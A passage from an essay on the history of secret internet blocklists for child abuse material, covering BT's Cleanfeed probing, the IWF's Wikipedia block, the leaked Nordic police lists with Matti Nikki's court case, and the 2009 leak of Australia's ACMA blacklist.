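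BT could instead have made the first stage ignore the unusual test messages that his program relied on. He thought this would be complicated to set up and need specialised hardware. He also expected that a tester could still tell the proxy's replies from a real website's by examining them closely.

BT could also have diverted more traffic than necessary. If it had sent traffic for whole blocks of 256 addresses through the proxies, a scan like his would have found all 256 Russian addresses diverted instead of 17, and the tester would have learned only that something in the block was on the list. Customers would have noticed no extra blocking, because the proxies would still have checked the exact page. The proxies would have had to handle more traffic, but he thought this might be entirely practical, depending on the size of the increase.

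BT could also have diverted suspect traffic only some of the time, so that a tester would have had to try each address repeatedly before trusting the result. But BT's existing equipment might not have been able to do this, and some customers would have reached abuse pages. Clayton found it "rather perverse" to protect a blocking system by making it fail some of the time.

The easiest defence was to look for scans in the proxy's logs and disconnect the customers responsible. A determined tester would probably lose several accounts before learning how slowly to scan to avoid detection, and slower scans would be less useful. But someone at BT would have to keep reading the logs, and testers could open new accounts for free.

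Each of these options sacrifices some of Cleanfeed's appeal, which was that it was cheap, precise and could more or less run itself. Clayton concluded that nobody could know the true cost of a blocking system until it had been seriously attacked, and that providers who treated one as "fit-and-forget" would fail in the long run.

### Brightview's repair

Another company, Brightview, tried the second defence almost at once. It ran several smaller British internet providers and had built a similar two-stage filter called WebMinder. In February 2005 it began offering WebMinder free to members of the providers' trade association, according to MarkJ (2005), a writer for the news site ISPreview. A few days after Clayton presented his paper at a workshop that summer, Brightview announced that the same scan had worked on WebMinder, but that the company had made the attack "no longer effective".

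Brightview had changed one line in its configuration so that the first stage discarded the kind of test message his program used. In a postscript to the paper, he acknowledged that this defeated the original scan and was neater than the fix he had imagined. His new version of the scan worked because the filter was in Britain, the websites were in Russia, and the replies still gave some indication of how far they had travelled. Replies from the real sites varied a little, while those from the filter were always the same and clearly came from nearby.

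One drawback of the new scan was that its test messages reached the hosting companies, which might notice them. Brightview could have disguised the distance as well, and he expected an arms race if it did. He thought a filter in this position could never be completely disguised, so a provider could make such an attack "arbitrarily difficult" but not defeat it altogether.

He supports this with experience but does not prove it. His first defence is a partial exception, because if every request goes through the same proxy, a tester has to guess page addresses one at a time.

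Providers kept installing these systems. *From child porn to China, in one Cleanfeed* (Edwards, 2006) reports that by 2006 the largest providers, which together had 90% of home broadband connections, were blocking from the IWF's list, and that the Home Office wanted the rest to follow by the end of 2007. Sky's filter from that year also had two stages, according to Arnold.

Clayton had warned that if Cleanfeed ever blocked material that was lawful to view, the legal obstacle to testing it would disappear and knowledge of its weaknesses would spread. BT later used Cleanfeed to carry out court orders against copyright-infringing sites, the first issued in October 2011. The researchers who later tested national filters in bulk mostly worked on lists of this less dangerous kind.

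### The Wikipedia block

In December 2008 a British filter revealed two of the entries on its blocklist without anyone scanning it. According to EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008), a member of the public reported a Wikipedia article to the IWF on 4 December. The article was about a 1976 album by a German heavy-metal band and included its original cover, which showed a naked child. Many countries had banned that cover, and the album had come out with a different one. The IWF judged the image potentially illegal and the next day added two Wikipedia pages to its list, the article and a page about the image's copyright status.

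*Six UK ISPs Restrict Wikipedia Access Following Child Porn Blacklist* (MarkJ, 2008) reports that six providers, including Virgin Media and TalkTalk, began filtering Wikipedia. Wikipedia's *Administrators' noticeboard/2008 IWF action* estimates that the block affected 95% of Britain's home internet users. The blocklist entries covered only two pages, but they flagged Wikipedia's IP address as suspect, so the providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through proxies.

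*Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008), Clayton's post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains how the filtering then disrupted editing on Wikipedia. Wikipedia lets people edit without an account and uses their IP addresses to tell helpful editors from vandals. Everyone behind a provider's proxies now appeared to share a handful of addresses. After a few vandals used those addresses, Wikipedia barred them, and large numbers of innocent people could no longer edit. They could not open accounts either, because Wikipedia did not accept registrations from a barred address.

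On a public discussion page, Wikipedia's administrators worked out from the proxies that the IWF had listed a Wikipedia page. By 15:13 on the first day, a little over three hours after the blocking started, they had identified both entries. Very few of Wikipedia's millions of pages were realistic candidates, and people remembered that the same image had caused a row in the United States that May, when the FBI looked into it.

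Once people knew about the entries, they also found mistakes in them. The IWF had listed the two web pages but not the image files it objected to. It said the providers' filters were designed for pages, but according to Light Blue Touchpaper, about a third of the addresses on its list had image-type endings. The IWF had also written the article's address with a lowercase first letter, while Wikipedia's own links used a capital. At least two providers' filters were case-sensitive, so their customers could still open the article.

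Public reports of which providers were blocking what were confused and sometimes contradictory. Some providers showed a notice that the page was forbidden, some showed an ordinary "not found" page, and others dropped the connection. BT seems to have started blocking only on the Monday, three days after the rest. People who used a different DNS server could bypass the filter without realising it and then report that there was no block. Tests by volunteers with ordinary browsers give noisy results, even when the volunteers know exactly which two pages to try.

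Zuckerman (2008), in *Censoring a little is hard. Censoring a lot is easy*, saw the episode as a lesson in how hard it is to censor the internet without breaking important parts of it. The filter was designed to affect only the listed pages, but the machinery that made this possible disrupted editing across the whole site. The disruption also exposed the block quickly. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that without it, the entries might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

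The IWF removed the article from its list on 9 December, after Wikipedia objected and the IWF completed its appeals procedure. According to *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* (MarkJ, 2008), the IWF still considered the image potentially illegal. *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK* (York, 2008) reports that it reversed its decision because the image had existed for a long time and was widely available. ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008) quotes the IWF as saying that it aimed to make such images less available but that "on this occasion our efforts have had the opposite effect".

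In this statement, the IWF conceded that an entry on its secret list had drawn people to the material, much as Bostrom's account of attention hazards would predict. The statement includes no viewing figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The entry was also unusual because the image had been in circulation for 32 years, its legality was debatable, and it was on one of the most popular websites in the country, which made the block a news story. Most entries on the list had none of these features, and most site owners did not have hundreds of volunteers who would notice a block within hours and a foundation that could contest it.

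## 2008–2013: The Nordic police lists and what people did with them

In December 2008, soon after the Wikipedia block, WikiLeaks published the full blocklist that the Danish police supplied to internet providers. The list dated from February 2008 and named 3,863 sites. WikiLeaks published the Norwegian police list in March 2009. The police had to send each list to every provider that ran the filter, so many people outside the police had copies.

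Both lists named whole domains in readable form, so outsiders could now check them against the web. Some wanted to show that the lists were wrong, and others to get the remaining abuse sites taken down. The Australian regulator added a WikiLeaks page containing the Danish list to its own blocklist. The Finnish police had already similarly blocked the site of a campaigner who worked out part of their list without a leak.

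### Matti Nikki's list

Finland started blocking later than its neighbours. In August 2005, officials from three ministries and the prosecutor general's office agreed that Finnish providers should voluntarily block foreign abuse sites, as providers in Britain and the other Nordic countries did. According to the government's 2006 bill, published by Finlex, the providers were willing, but the police doubted that they could legally give the providers a list. Parliament passed a law in December 2006 to allow it. Kimppa, a Finnish academic, writes that the list was meant for sites that nobody could take down by legal means, in Finland or through international cooperation. He adds that the government called the scheme voluntary while promising to make it compulsory if providers stayed out.

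A customer who tried to open a listed domain got a page explaining that the police list blocked it. Customers could therefore check whether a domain was listed by trying to open it, without the measurements Clayton had needed in Britain. Matti Nikki, a Finnish software developer who opposed the scheme, collected links to pornographic sites and used a program to try loading them. By early January 2008 it had tried about 100,000 sites and found 785 that the filter blocked. He published the blocked domains on a website whose name means "child porn info", and wrote that the large majority held legal pornography.

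The campaign group Electronic Frontier Finland (Effi) wrote in EDRi's *Finland* (2011) that Nikki eventually found nearly a thousand listed domains. Only about a dozen seemed to contain illegal material, and he left those off his website. Volunteers who checked 1,047 addresses from his list in February 2008 reported that 879 held only legal pornography and nine held child abuse images. Index on Censorship's *Anti-censorship site shut down* (2008) gives a higher total for his list, over 1,500 sites. If the volunteers worked from the published list, it included some illegal sites at first. But Effi and the volunteers both put the share of abuse sites at around one in a hundred.

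That share does not tell us how accurate the whole police list was. Nikki's candidates were mostly adult sites that he could find through links, so he was bound to find the entries where the police had listed ordinary pornography. He would have missed an abuse site that no adult site linked to. WILMap's *Act 1068/2006, on the Measures Preventing the Propagation of Child pornography*, an entry in Stanford's database of internet liability law, puts the list at some 4,000 entries. If it was anywhere near that size in 2008, he had seen about a quarter of it.

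Nikki did find real errors in the list. According to Effi, it included the website of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, and a memorial page for a Thai princess. It also included the top five Google results for "gay porn", none of which had anything to do with children. The police were also slow to act on some of the sites that did hold abuse images. Effi says Nikki reported such sites to them and a year later found them still online and on the blocklist.

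### The police list their critic

The police accused Nikki of distributing child pornography, and in February 2008 they added his website to the list. A chief inspector said that the list covered sites with at least one illegal image and sites that linked to one. Nikki suspected that he had triggered the listing by turning his plain-text addresses into clickable links. Google's search results contained the same links, but when asked why Google was not on the list, an officer replied that "Google is a browser".

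EDRi's 2009 report *Finland* says that the police questioned Nikki and that prosecutors considered charging him but did not. The police still refused to take his site off the list. Meanwhile, other people had copied the site to servers elsewhere, as Peacefire's supporters had done with the Cyber Patrol essay.

Nikki argued in court that the 2006 law let the police list foreign websites that contained child pornography, whereas his was on a Finnish server and contained none. In May 2009 the Helsinki Administrative Court held that nobody could appeal against a listing. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned this ruling in September 2010 and sent the case back. In May 2011 the Helsinki court ruled, by two judges to one, that the police could not list domestic sites. It did not decide whether they could have listed the same website on a foreign server. It also left Nikki to pay his own legal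 costs because the law had been unclear.

The third judge thought Nikki was getting round the law by "distributing foreign child porn via a website in Finland". On 26 August 2013 the Supreme Administrative Court took a similar view and restored the block. According to WILMap's summary, the court held that a site linking to blocked targets helped to spread child pornography, which was grounds for listing it. EDRi's *The Finnish Supreme court rules on blocking anti-censorship site* (2013) adds that the court put society's duty to protect children above freedom of speech and feared that other sites could get round the filter in the same way. Since the links led to foreign sites, it did not matter that Nikki's server was in Finland.

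Effi had insisted that every domain on Nikki's site appeared to hold legal content. But Techdirt's *Finnish Court OKs Censorship Of Anti-Censorship Site* (2013) says that the police compared his addresses with their own list and concluded that he was linking to abuse images. That comparison proves little if most of the police list was wrong. Someone would have had to check the sites themselves to settle the matter, and their contents could change from month to month.

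Even if some of the links did lead to abuse images, blocking Nikki's site probably would not have kept many people from them. The block worked only at providers that used the police list, and their customers could not open the listed domains either. Customers of other providers, and anyone who knew how to bypass the filter, could read his list and follow the links. The block made a difference mainly to someone who might read the list on a filtered connection and then use it on an unfiltered one.

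It could also affect fewer and fewer people. Effi wrote in 2011 that the list was "silently falling into disuse", and according to WILMap, almost all providers have stopped using it. In January 2019 Nikki wrote that he had just learned his site had been off the police list for years, although his own provider was still blocking it.

### Writing to the hosts

In 2009 and 2010, Germany debated whether to introduce the same kind of blocking. Supporters said it was needed for sites in countries where the authorities would not act. AK Zensur, a German group that opposed the plan, used the leaked Nordic lists to test this claim.

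Alvar Freude, a member of the group, emailed the abuse departments of hosting companies whose servers appeared to hold listed sites. AK Zensur's *Access Blocking means looking away instead of acting* (2010) reports that 61 websites were offline within 12 hours. The first replies came within minutes, and companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, Russia and Germany responded. CareChild, a charity, tried the same thing with domains from a Danish list. According to the German monthly Blätter, hosts checked and took down three quarters of them within 48 hours.

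These results show that many hosts will act quickly on an email from a stranger. They are weaker evidence about what was on the sites, because a company that receives a complaint about child abuse images has good reason to delete the material before checking it. AK Zensur also does not say how many sites Freude reported, so his success rate is unknown.

In September 2010 the group ran a more careful test. It wrote software to select, categorise and locate 167 domains as a representative sample of those Denmark was blocking. More than half of the sites no longer existed. Three contained material that the group thought could count as child pornography. Two of those had been on the Danish list since 2008, and the police in Sweden, Norway and Finland had listed them too.

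Freude then reported all three sites. Two were on American servers, and the hosts removed them within 30 minutes, at about 10 p.m. on a Friday on the US east coast. The third was hosted in the Netherlands, but its domain name was registered in India. The Indian registry disabled the name the following Tuesday, three hours after he wrote.

AK Zensur presented the result as three abuse sites out of 167, or 1.8%. The Danish police were not necessarily wrong about the other 164, because more than half of the sample had gone offline and nobody could still tell what those sites had held when the police listed them. Some may have disappeared because they were illegal. At most 83 sites were still up, so the share of abuse material among live entries was at least 3.6%. Campaigners judged the content, and a Danish officer applying Danish law might have counted more abuse sites. But the test is good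 evidence that the police rarely removed dead entries from the list, and the two sites that stayed up for two years are hard to excuse when an email was enough to take them down.

AK Zensur quotes an analysis of a Danish list by Germany's federal police, the BKA, which found 1,148 of the listed sites in the United States, 199 in Germany, 79 in the Netherlands and 57 in Canada. These figures also undercut the BKA's claim that much of the material was in countries where prosecution was impossible, but the group complained that the BKA kept repeating it.

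Police have a reason to be slower than a campaigner who emails hosts directly. The German government's *Bericht über die im Jahr 2014 ergriffenen Maßnahmen zum Zweck der Löschung* (2015), a report to parliament on removals, explains that when the server is in Germany, hotlines generally leave the first step to the BKA so as not to endanger the criminal investigation. One hotline contacts hosts itself, but only after a delay agreed with the police. Someone who writes to a host without telling the police may get the images removed but lose the evidence against whoever put them there.

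The German parliament repealed its blocking law in December 2011 and chose removal instead. For material abroad, the BKA alerts the police in the country concerned, while the hotlines alert their partners in INHOPE. In 2014 the BKA passed on 1,601 foreign addresses, of which 68% were gone within a week and 91% within four weeks. The figures for 2013 were 55% and 77%, though the government says the second would have been 94% without one unusual case. These removals were much slower than Freude's half-hour, but the figures cover every foreign address the BKA handled in a year, whereas his fastest results come from three sites.

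About 146 of the 1,601 addresses were still up after four weeks. The BKA passes addresses it cannot get removed to the authority that keeps Germany's index of harmful media, which adds them to the file for filter makers. That file also holds other foreign sites classed as harmful to young people, but anyone who could pick out the BKA's additions should have a far better guide to abuse images than the Danish list. The BKA has judged each of those pages illegal and first tried to get it removed. The Danish list was a poor guide partly because the police maintained it badly.

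The German index became public in July 2014, and the government's report says that some of the published addresses led to criminal content. To rule out spreading it further, the BKA stopped submitting such addresses to the index until March 2015. For about eight months, the filters therefore received no new entries for the pages that had proved hardest to remove.

### Did anyone use the lists to find abuse images?

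Judges, police and opponents of blocking all thought that an exposed list could help people find abuse images. AK Zensur argued against blocking on this ground, saying that outsiders could deduce a whole list by probing and that "pedophiles could therefore use these lists to find the content in question". It gave no example of this happening, though one would have strengthened its case. EDRi's reports on Nikki contain no example either, but EDRi took his side and had no access to police files. In its report, the German government described the 2014 publication as a risk but did not say whether anyone had exploited it.

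AK Zensur's sample suggests that someone using the Danish list to look for abuse images in September 2010 would have opened about 56 domains for every one that had them, and more than half would have been dead. How much the list would have helped depends on how the person would have searched otherwise. The filter Nikki tested blocked 785 of about 100,000 sites. If those 785 included every abuse site in the 100,000, a person with his results had about 127 times fewer sites to search, which is the kind of saving Bostrom had in mind, even though nearly all of the 785 were legal.

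The factor of 127 probably far overstates the real help, since nobody looks for abuse images by opening adult sites at random. People who want them may get addresses from one another or use services outside the web. Neither Nikki nor AK Zensur measured how quickly such people find material by their usual means, which would be the right comparison.

It would be difficult to measure how many people used the lists to find child abuse images. Anyone who did so committed a crime and is unlikely to tell a researcher. The best evidence would be on seized computers, where an examiner could look for a copy of a list and check whether the computer's owner had opened sites from it. Only the police can do that. Such evidence would show that some offenders used a list, but not how many, or whether they would have found the same images without it.

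Counting visits to the listed sites would run into other problems. The records belong to the people running the sites or to their hosting companies, and opening the sites to study them may be illegal. An increase after a leak would also include people with other motives. Nikki's volunteers opened hundreds of listed sites to check what was on them, and AK Zensur had to find out what its sample contained. Not knowing visitors' motives also makes it hard to learn whether blocking a site attracts visitors to it. A provider can count how often customers reach the block page, as BT did in 2004, but it can't tell from the count why they tried to open the site.

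The index became public in mid-2014, but national statistics are too coarse to show any effect on offenders. The number of foreign addresses that the BKA passed on fell from 3,504 in 2013 to 1,601 in 2014, and the government could not say why. It suggested that the public might be reporting differently, that offenders might have moved to file-sharing networks or the anonymity network Tor, or that hosting companies might be catching more themselves.

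AK Zensur had complained that only the BKA, an interested party, held the data on removals. The group asked for independent people to compile the statistics and record the exact address in every case. Although it opposed secret blocklists, it proposed that these addresses stay classified for as long as the abuse material was online.

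## 2009: The leak of the Australian regulator's blacklist

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published two versions of the blocklist that a tribunal had let the Australian regulator keep secret in 2002. The regulator, by then part of the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), still sent the list to makers of filter programs that families could choose to install. But the communications minister, Stephen Conroy, wanted every internet provider in the country to use it to block pages. Several providers were about to test whether this would work, so the list's contents now mattered to people who had never installed a filter.

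### A complaint made to settle an argument

In early January, members of Whirlpool, an Australian web forum about internet services, were arguing about whether ACMA's list held anything besides child abuse images. One member, using the name Foad, reported an anti-abortion page to ACMA to see how it would react, according to Computerworld. ACMA decided the page was prohibited and included its address in a reply to Foad. The address then spread across internet forums.

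The complaints procedure had let anyone find out whether ACMA had prohibited a page by reporting it and waiting a few days for a reply. This was far too slow for rebuilding a list of a thousand pages, but a single answer was enough to show that the list went beyond child abuse. ACMA later stopped putting addresses in its replies, which kept it from circulating banned links. But it still had to tell complainants the outcome, so they could learn whether the page they had reported was prohibited.

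In March ACMA sent Whirlpool's hosting company, Bulletproof Networks, a notice to delete the link. SmartCompany reports that Bulletproof had until 6 p.m. on the next business day and faced fines of up to A$11,000 a day. ACMA had also put two WikiLeaks pages on its list. According to Index on Censorship's *Australia censors Wikileaks page* (2009), one contained the Danish police list and the other was the press release explaining why WikiLeaks was publishing it.

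On Thursday 19 March, WikiLeaks published a file of 2,395 web addresses dated 6 August 2008. ZDNet Australia's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist* reports that the people who posted it called it a protest against the A$11,000 fines and complained that Australia had joined China and the United Arab Emirates as the only countries censoring WikiLeaks. By their account, ACMA's attempt to suppress one link helped prompt the release of the whole list. Late on Friday, WikiLeaks posted a second file with entries up to 18 March 2009.

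### Whose list was it?

Conroy said at once that the first file was not ACMA's list. Gizmodo Australia printed his statement and one from ACMA, who said that its list had 1,061 entries in August 2008 and had never been as long as 2,300. Both admitted that the two lists overlapped, but Conroy said ACMA had never listed or even investigated some of the published addresses. If the file contained all 1,061 of ACMA's entries, its other 1,334 addresses were unexplained.

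On Friday morning, Mark Newton, an engineer at the internet provider Internode, wrote on a network operators' mailing list that the file was most likely ACMA's list plus about 1,300 addresses from the maker of a filter program. A Whirlpool member had described how to get a file with ACMA's name on it out of one such program, and several others had repeated the steps to check them. Four minutes later, an ACMA employee replied in *That list* (Naughton, 2009) that they had been "90% sure that's where it would have come from" and promised to tell whoever was looking into it.

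Irene Graham, who had argued the 2002 case for Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), posted *ACMA Internet Filter List Leaked* to a different mailing list as rene (2009). She asked whether filter makers actually deleted addresses when ACMA told them to. If they did not, some of the surplus could be old ACMA entries.

The Australian Senate's *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009) contains figures that make this plausible. ACMA sent filter makers 1,812 addresses in 2007 and 1,206 in 2008, including some duplicates. A company that started in January 2007 and never deleted anything would by early August 2008 have collected about

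1,812 + (7/12 × 1,206) ≈ 2,500 addresses,

slightly more than the published file contained. Old entries could therefore account for the whole surplus, as far as the numbers go.

Addresses that ACMA had already removed from its own list explain part of the surplus in the leaked file. The August file included a Queensland dentist's page, which ACMA later told the Senate it had removed in May. If Conroy was right that ACMA had never listed some of the addresses, the filter maker had added others itself. The surplus was therefore probably a mixture, and a reader of the file could not tell which addresses came from ACMA and which from the filter maker. According to iTnews' *Transcript*, Conroy gave a third explanation in December, that internet providers had added material for their own filtering. This is hard to reconcile with ACMA's conclusion that the file came out of a filter program.

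There was also evidence that the leaked file included ACMA's list. The file gave the date each address was added, and Electronic Frontiers Australia found that the numbers of addresses added closely tracked ACMA's published counts of refused material for the same periods.

The second file was harder to disown. It was much shorter, and it included the anti-abortion page and WikiLeaks, both of which ACMA had confirmed were on its blacklist. ACMA had added the anti-abortion page only that January, so whoever supplied the file apparently had a recent copy. A forger could have added a few well-known entries to an old list, but Conroy soon conceded that the file appeared "to be closer" to the real one. By December he was describing it as "reasonably resembling the ACMA blacklist".

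### A copy in every filter

ACMA reached the same conclusion as Newton. On 25 May 2009 Nerida O'Loughlin, one of its general managers, told an Australian Senate committee that staff had first worried about their own security, but that it had become "very clear" that the list came from a filter. Someone had probably decoded the list, as Jansson and Skala had done with Cyber Patrol's nine years earlier, although the episode became known as a leak. WikiLeaks published instructions for extracting the list, according to Stilgherrian's *Another leaked blacklist, another two Crikey stories*.

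ACMA had always encrypted the full list when sending it to filter makers, and it released the password only after they had replied. These steps protected the list on its way to the filter makers but not the copies later installed on customers' computers, which had the same weakness as Cyber Patrol's.

Some filter makers did little to hide their copies of the blacklist. iTnews' *Hacked filter reveals blacklist in 30 seconds* reports that three security specialists examined Integard, a government-approved filter made in Brisbane, and said they could expose its list of banned addresses in about half a minute. It is unclear whether the files on WikiLeaks came from Integard or another product, but when a list has many holders, one poorly protected copy can expose it.

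ACMA also did not know much about who held its list. In March it said it supplied the list to fourteen filter makers, and in May it said thirteen. After the leak it asked them all about their security, but only eight had answered by the May hearing. Andree Wright, who had given evidence for the regulator in 2002, explained that one or two of the others had stopped using the list before the leak, and that staff had changed at some of the rest. So ACMA's authorised recipients still included at least one company that no longer used the list.

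### What was on it

Because opening an abuse page was a crime, many people judged the first file by the sites' names. The Sydney Morning Herald concluded that about half of the sites had nothing to do with child abuse material, according to PinkNews' *Australian government to ‘block’ gay websites* (2009). Sophos, a computer security company, compared the file with its own blocking product. Cluley reports in *Has Australian list of banned websites been leaked?* that the product already blocked most of the sites as inappropriate or illegal, many of them for child abuse.

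The rest included lawful gay and straight pornography, online poker and betting sites, YouTube videos, Wikipedia articles and pages about euthanasia. Electronic Frontiers Australia also found a MySpace profile, a satirical encyclopedia and a tour operator. Others found two bus companies, a caravan park, a boarding kennel, a school canteen consultant and the dentist.

Some entries were too badly written to work. In *Dentist's website on Aussie blacklist*, Stilgherrian (2009) pointed to an address that contained a session key, a temporary code that a website gives to a single visitor. Nobody else would request that exact address, so the entry blocked no one.

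EFA soon added a warning to its press release to be cautious in commenting on individual sites, because the filter maker might have chosen them. But Betfair's chief executive was furious with the government over the listing of his betting site, according to Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked*. A company selling a filter to families might well block gambling on its own initiative, and Gizmodo Australia guessed that this was why the file contained so many gambling sites.

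ACMA's own figures are a better guide to its list. At the end of April 2009 the list had 977 entries. About 51% were "refused classification", and about 32% of the whole list was child abuse material. iTnews' *AFP abandons legal pursuit over blacklist leak* gives a later breakdown of 1,254 entries: 51% refused classification, 40% X-rated and 8% restricted to adults. Nearly half of the list was therefore material that the censors' rules did not refuse outright. Crikey, an Australian news site critical of ACMA, overstated the case when it wrote that the "vast majority" of entries were criminal and highly objectionable.

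Conroy's statement on the day of the leak had mentioned child abuse, rape, bestiality and instruction in crime, but not ordinary pornography. ACMA had told senators before the leak that just under half of the list was child abuse material. The leak added the individual entries, which made it possible to find mistakes.

### The dentist and the photographer

Kelly Wilson, a manager at the dental practice, learned from a newspaper reporter that its site was on the list. She told Gelineau (2009), in *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*, that ACMA had confirmed the listing but had not explained why. The practice knew that someone had hacked its site more than a year earlier and briefly redirected visitors to an adult site. It had quickly moved to another internet provider after the hack.

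In May 2009, ACMA said that criminals had hijacked pages on about half a dozen Australian business websites in January 2008 and used them to lead visitors to child abuse images hosted abroad. ACMA had listed the particular pages, then removed them from its list when it reviewed the list in May 2008. Conroy had said on television that the dentist's site was "never blocked in Australia", but ACMA gave evidence that the page had been on its list for months.

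On this account the original listing was defensible. But the page was still in a filter maker's copy in August, three months after ACMA dropped it, so that maker's customers may have been unable to open it. ACMA could have found this by inspecting the copies, but there is no sign that it did before the leak.

Owners had little chance of finding such mistakes. ACMA had to notify the host when prohibited material was hosted in Australia, but not when it was hosted abroad. O'Loughlin said that ACMA would look into a listing if the owner approached it. When Scott Ludlam, a Greens senator, asked how owners would know that they were on a secret list, she replied, "That is an issue." She later added that anyone affected could go to the Ombudsman or the Federal Court, but Ludlam pointed out that secrecy limited this right too. Jocelyn Ashcroft, the canteen consultant, asked ACMA directly and was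 told that her site was not on the official list, but since she could not see the list, she did not know what to believe.

The clearest error was the inclusion on ACMA's list of a page showing work by Bill Henson, an Australian photographer whose pictures of nude children had drawn complaints. The classification board had rated the page PG, suitable for children with a parent's guidance. A week after the first leak, Conroy blamed a "technical error inside ACMA", according to iTnews' *Conroy gaffe defeats purpose of net filter policy*. He said he had asked ACMA to recheck the entire list and that staff were working on it overnight.

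ACMA's list had about 1,100 entries on 17 March and 977 on 30 April. O'Loughlin attributed the drop to routine removal of dead addresses, which is quite possible, since the list lost over a thousand entries in 2008. But the publicity directly prompted the overnight check, and the minister might never have admitted the Henson error if the page had stayed secret.

### The case against publishing

Conroy called the publication "grossly irresponsible" and warned that any Australian involved was at serious risk of prosecution. His best argument, made in the December interview, was that a list of banned web pages, unlike a list of banned books or films, gives "immediate access to the content". This answers Graham's comparison with the banned film *Salò* fairly well for live abuse pages, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding the web address of a poker site or a photographer.

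The second file was more dangerous than the first. The first was seven months old, and ACMA said that many of its addresses no longer worked. Wright told the Senate that child abuse material typically moved within two months, so few of the abuse pages in that file were likely to be live. The second file was two days old. If about a third of its entries were abuse pages, as in ACMA's April figures, it contained roughly 350 of them. That share is far higher than AK Zensur later found in its Danish sample. The minister's argument was therefore stronger for the second file, which he also had more trouble disowning.

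Demand for the list was high. WikiLeaks was offline for most of the weekend after it posted the second file, and it blamed "high traffic, hardware failures and weekend unavailabilities", according to iTnews' *ACMA blacklist proves too popular for Wikileaks*. This fits Wright's 2002 fear that people would be drawn to "forbidden fruit". But, as with the Nordic lists, nobody knows how many readers opened the addresses. At the May hearing, neither Conroy nor ACMA cited a case of someone using the files to find abuse images.

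The leak was also a first, rough test of the tribunal's prediction that publication would reduce complaints and put off foreign hotlines. ACMA received 602 valid complaints in the year to June 2007 and 1,002 in the ten months to April 2009. O'Loughlin thought the public had become more aware that it could complain. Only the last six weeks of the second period came after the leak, so complaints may have fallen later, but she did not report a fall.

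The leak evidently did not end ACMA's relationship with the IWF hotline. ACMA was discussing the use of the IWF's list in May 2009 and was "working closely" with the IWF by early 2010. But ACMA had tightened its security in the meantime, and the IWF might have reacted differently if ACMA had published the addresses deliberately.

### Would a list sent to every provider leak?

Critics of the mandatory filter had expected a leak. In October 2008 Newton predicted that the list would leak even if the government implemented the filter perfectly. The System Administrators Guild of Australia republished his prediction in iTnews' *Dump the botched net filter* after the leak. When ACMA listed the Danish page, EFA warned that the Danish leak showed how easily ACMA's own list could get out once internet providers had it. Boing Boing quoted EFA's statement in *Post one of Australia's banned links, get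 fined AU$11,000/day* (2009).

Senator Simon Birmingham, an opposition critic of the filter, agreed with Conroy that a public list was dangerous. He said that finding horrific sites was usually like finding a needle in a haystack, but became easy when a government document listed their addresses. He concluded that the government should not hand copies of the list to hundreds of companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 1% chance of exposing the list in a given year. The chance that at least one of 13 holders exposes it is then 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. With 300 holders, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Better security at each company lowers the risk, but each additional holder raises it, and a published list cannot be recalled.

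The Australian leak is weaker evidence for this argument than the critics suggested, because the list came from software that anyone could take apart at home. A provider would keep its copy on its own equipment. Customers could probe the filter, as Clayton had done, but could not open the file. Anthony Pillion, whose company Webshield was in the trial, told iTnews that the trial lists were encrypted and "far more secure" (*Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*). The Danish leak is a closer precedent, because the Danish police did send their list to providers.

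In Britain, however, the IWF had been supplying its blocklist to internet providers for years, and no full copy is known to have leaked by then. A leak was likely if hundreds of Australian providers held the list for long enough, but EFA went too far in calling it inevitable and suggesting it might come within a month.

The government could also have tried to avoid distributing the list. When Ludlam asked how many providers would receive it, Conroy said he believed New Zealand had found a way to filter without handing out copies. He admitted he was no expert, and he did not explain how it worked.

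### What happened to the list and the filter

ACMA stopped sending weekly blacklist updates to filter makers in March. It resumed them in mid-May, but only for companies that had satisfied its questions about security. iTnews later described the suspension as lasting six months. Abuse pages tended to move within two months, so even the shorter gap left the filters badly out of date on the material that mattered most.

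The industry association then retested the filters under new security rules, and only makers whose filters passed could receive the list. ACMA also strengthened the encryption it used to send the list. O'Loughlin told senators in February 2010 that the system was now more robust, but she could not say whether ACMA itself had tried to break into any of the filters.

ACMA referred the leak to the Australian Federal Police in May 2009, about two months after it happened. By the following February the police had dropped the matter, partly because they thought a prosecution was unlikely to succeed and partly because they had other priorities. WikiLeaks had made prosecution harder by receiving and publishing its documents in Sweden, where the law protected the anonymity of its sources, according to The Register's *Wikileaks tells Aus censorship minister to rack off*. EFA thought the law was unclear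 about lists of links, but warned that a prosecutor could certainly argue that distributing the list made abuse material available. It advised people not to publish the list, since the penalty might be up to ten years in prison.

In November 2010, ACMA said its list no longer contained any WikiLeaks pages, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Wikileaks taken off Australian blacklist* (2010).

Conroy said in May 2009 that the leak would "not affect government policy", but he began looking for ways to let outsiders check the list. iTnews' *Conroy mulls review of ACMA blacklist* reports that he was considering regular reviews by a panel of eminent people, a parliamentary committee or the classification board. In December he also proposed a notice on blocked pages telling people where to complain. This would help a wrongly listed dentist, but also anyone probing the filter, as the Finnish block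 page had helped Nikki.

Conroy narrowed the planned filter, now saying that providers would have to block only material refused classification, about half of ACMA's list. Stilgherrian, who had collected seven earlier public statements about what the filter would block, did not accept that this had been the plan all along. The change came soon after the leak showed Australians how much else was on the list, though Conroy did not give that as the reason.

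*Australia Releases Report on Web Filter Test as Plans Proceed* (Prince, 2009) reports that on 15 December 2009 the government released the results of its trial and announced that it would legislate the following year. The leak therefore did not end the plan, although the System Administrators Guild had called the damage "fatal", but the law was never passed. The leak was only one of the plan's difficulties. Three of the largest providers had already pulled out of the trial by late March, the Associated Press (2009) reported, and the industry objected that filtering would slow connections and miss abuse images traded over file-sharing networks.

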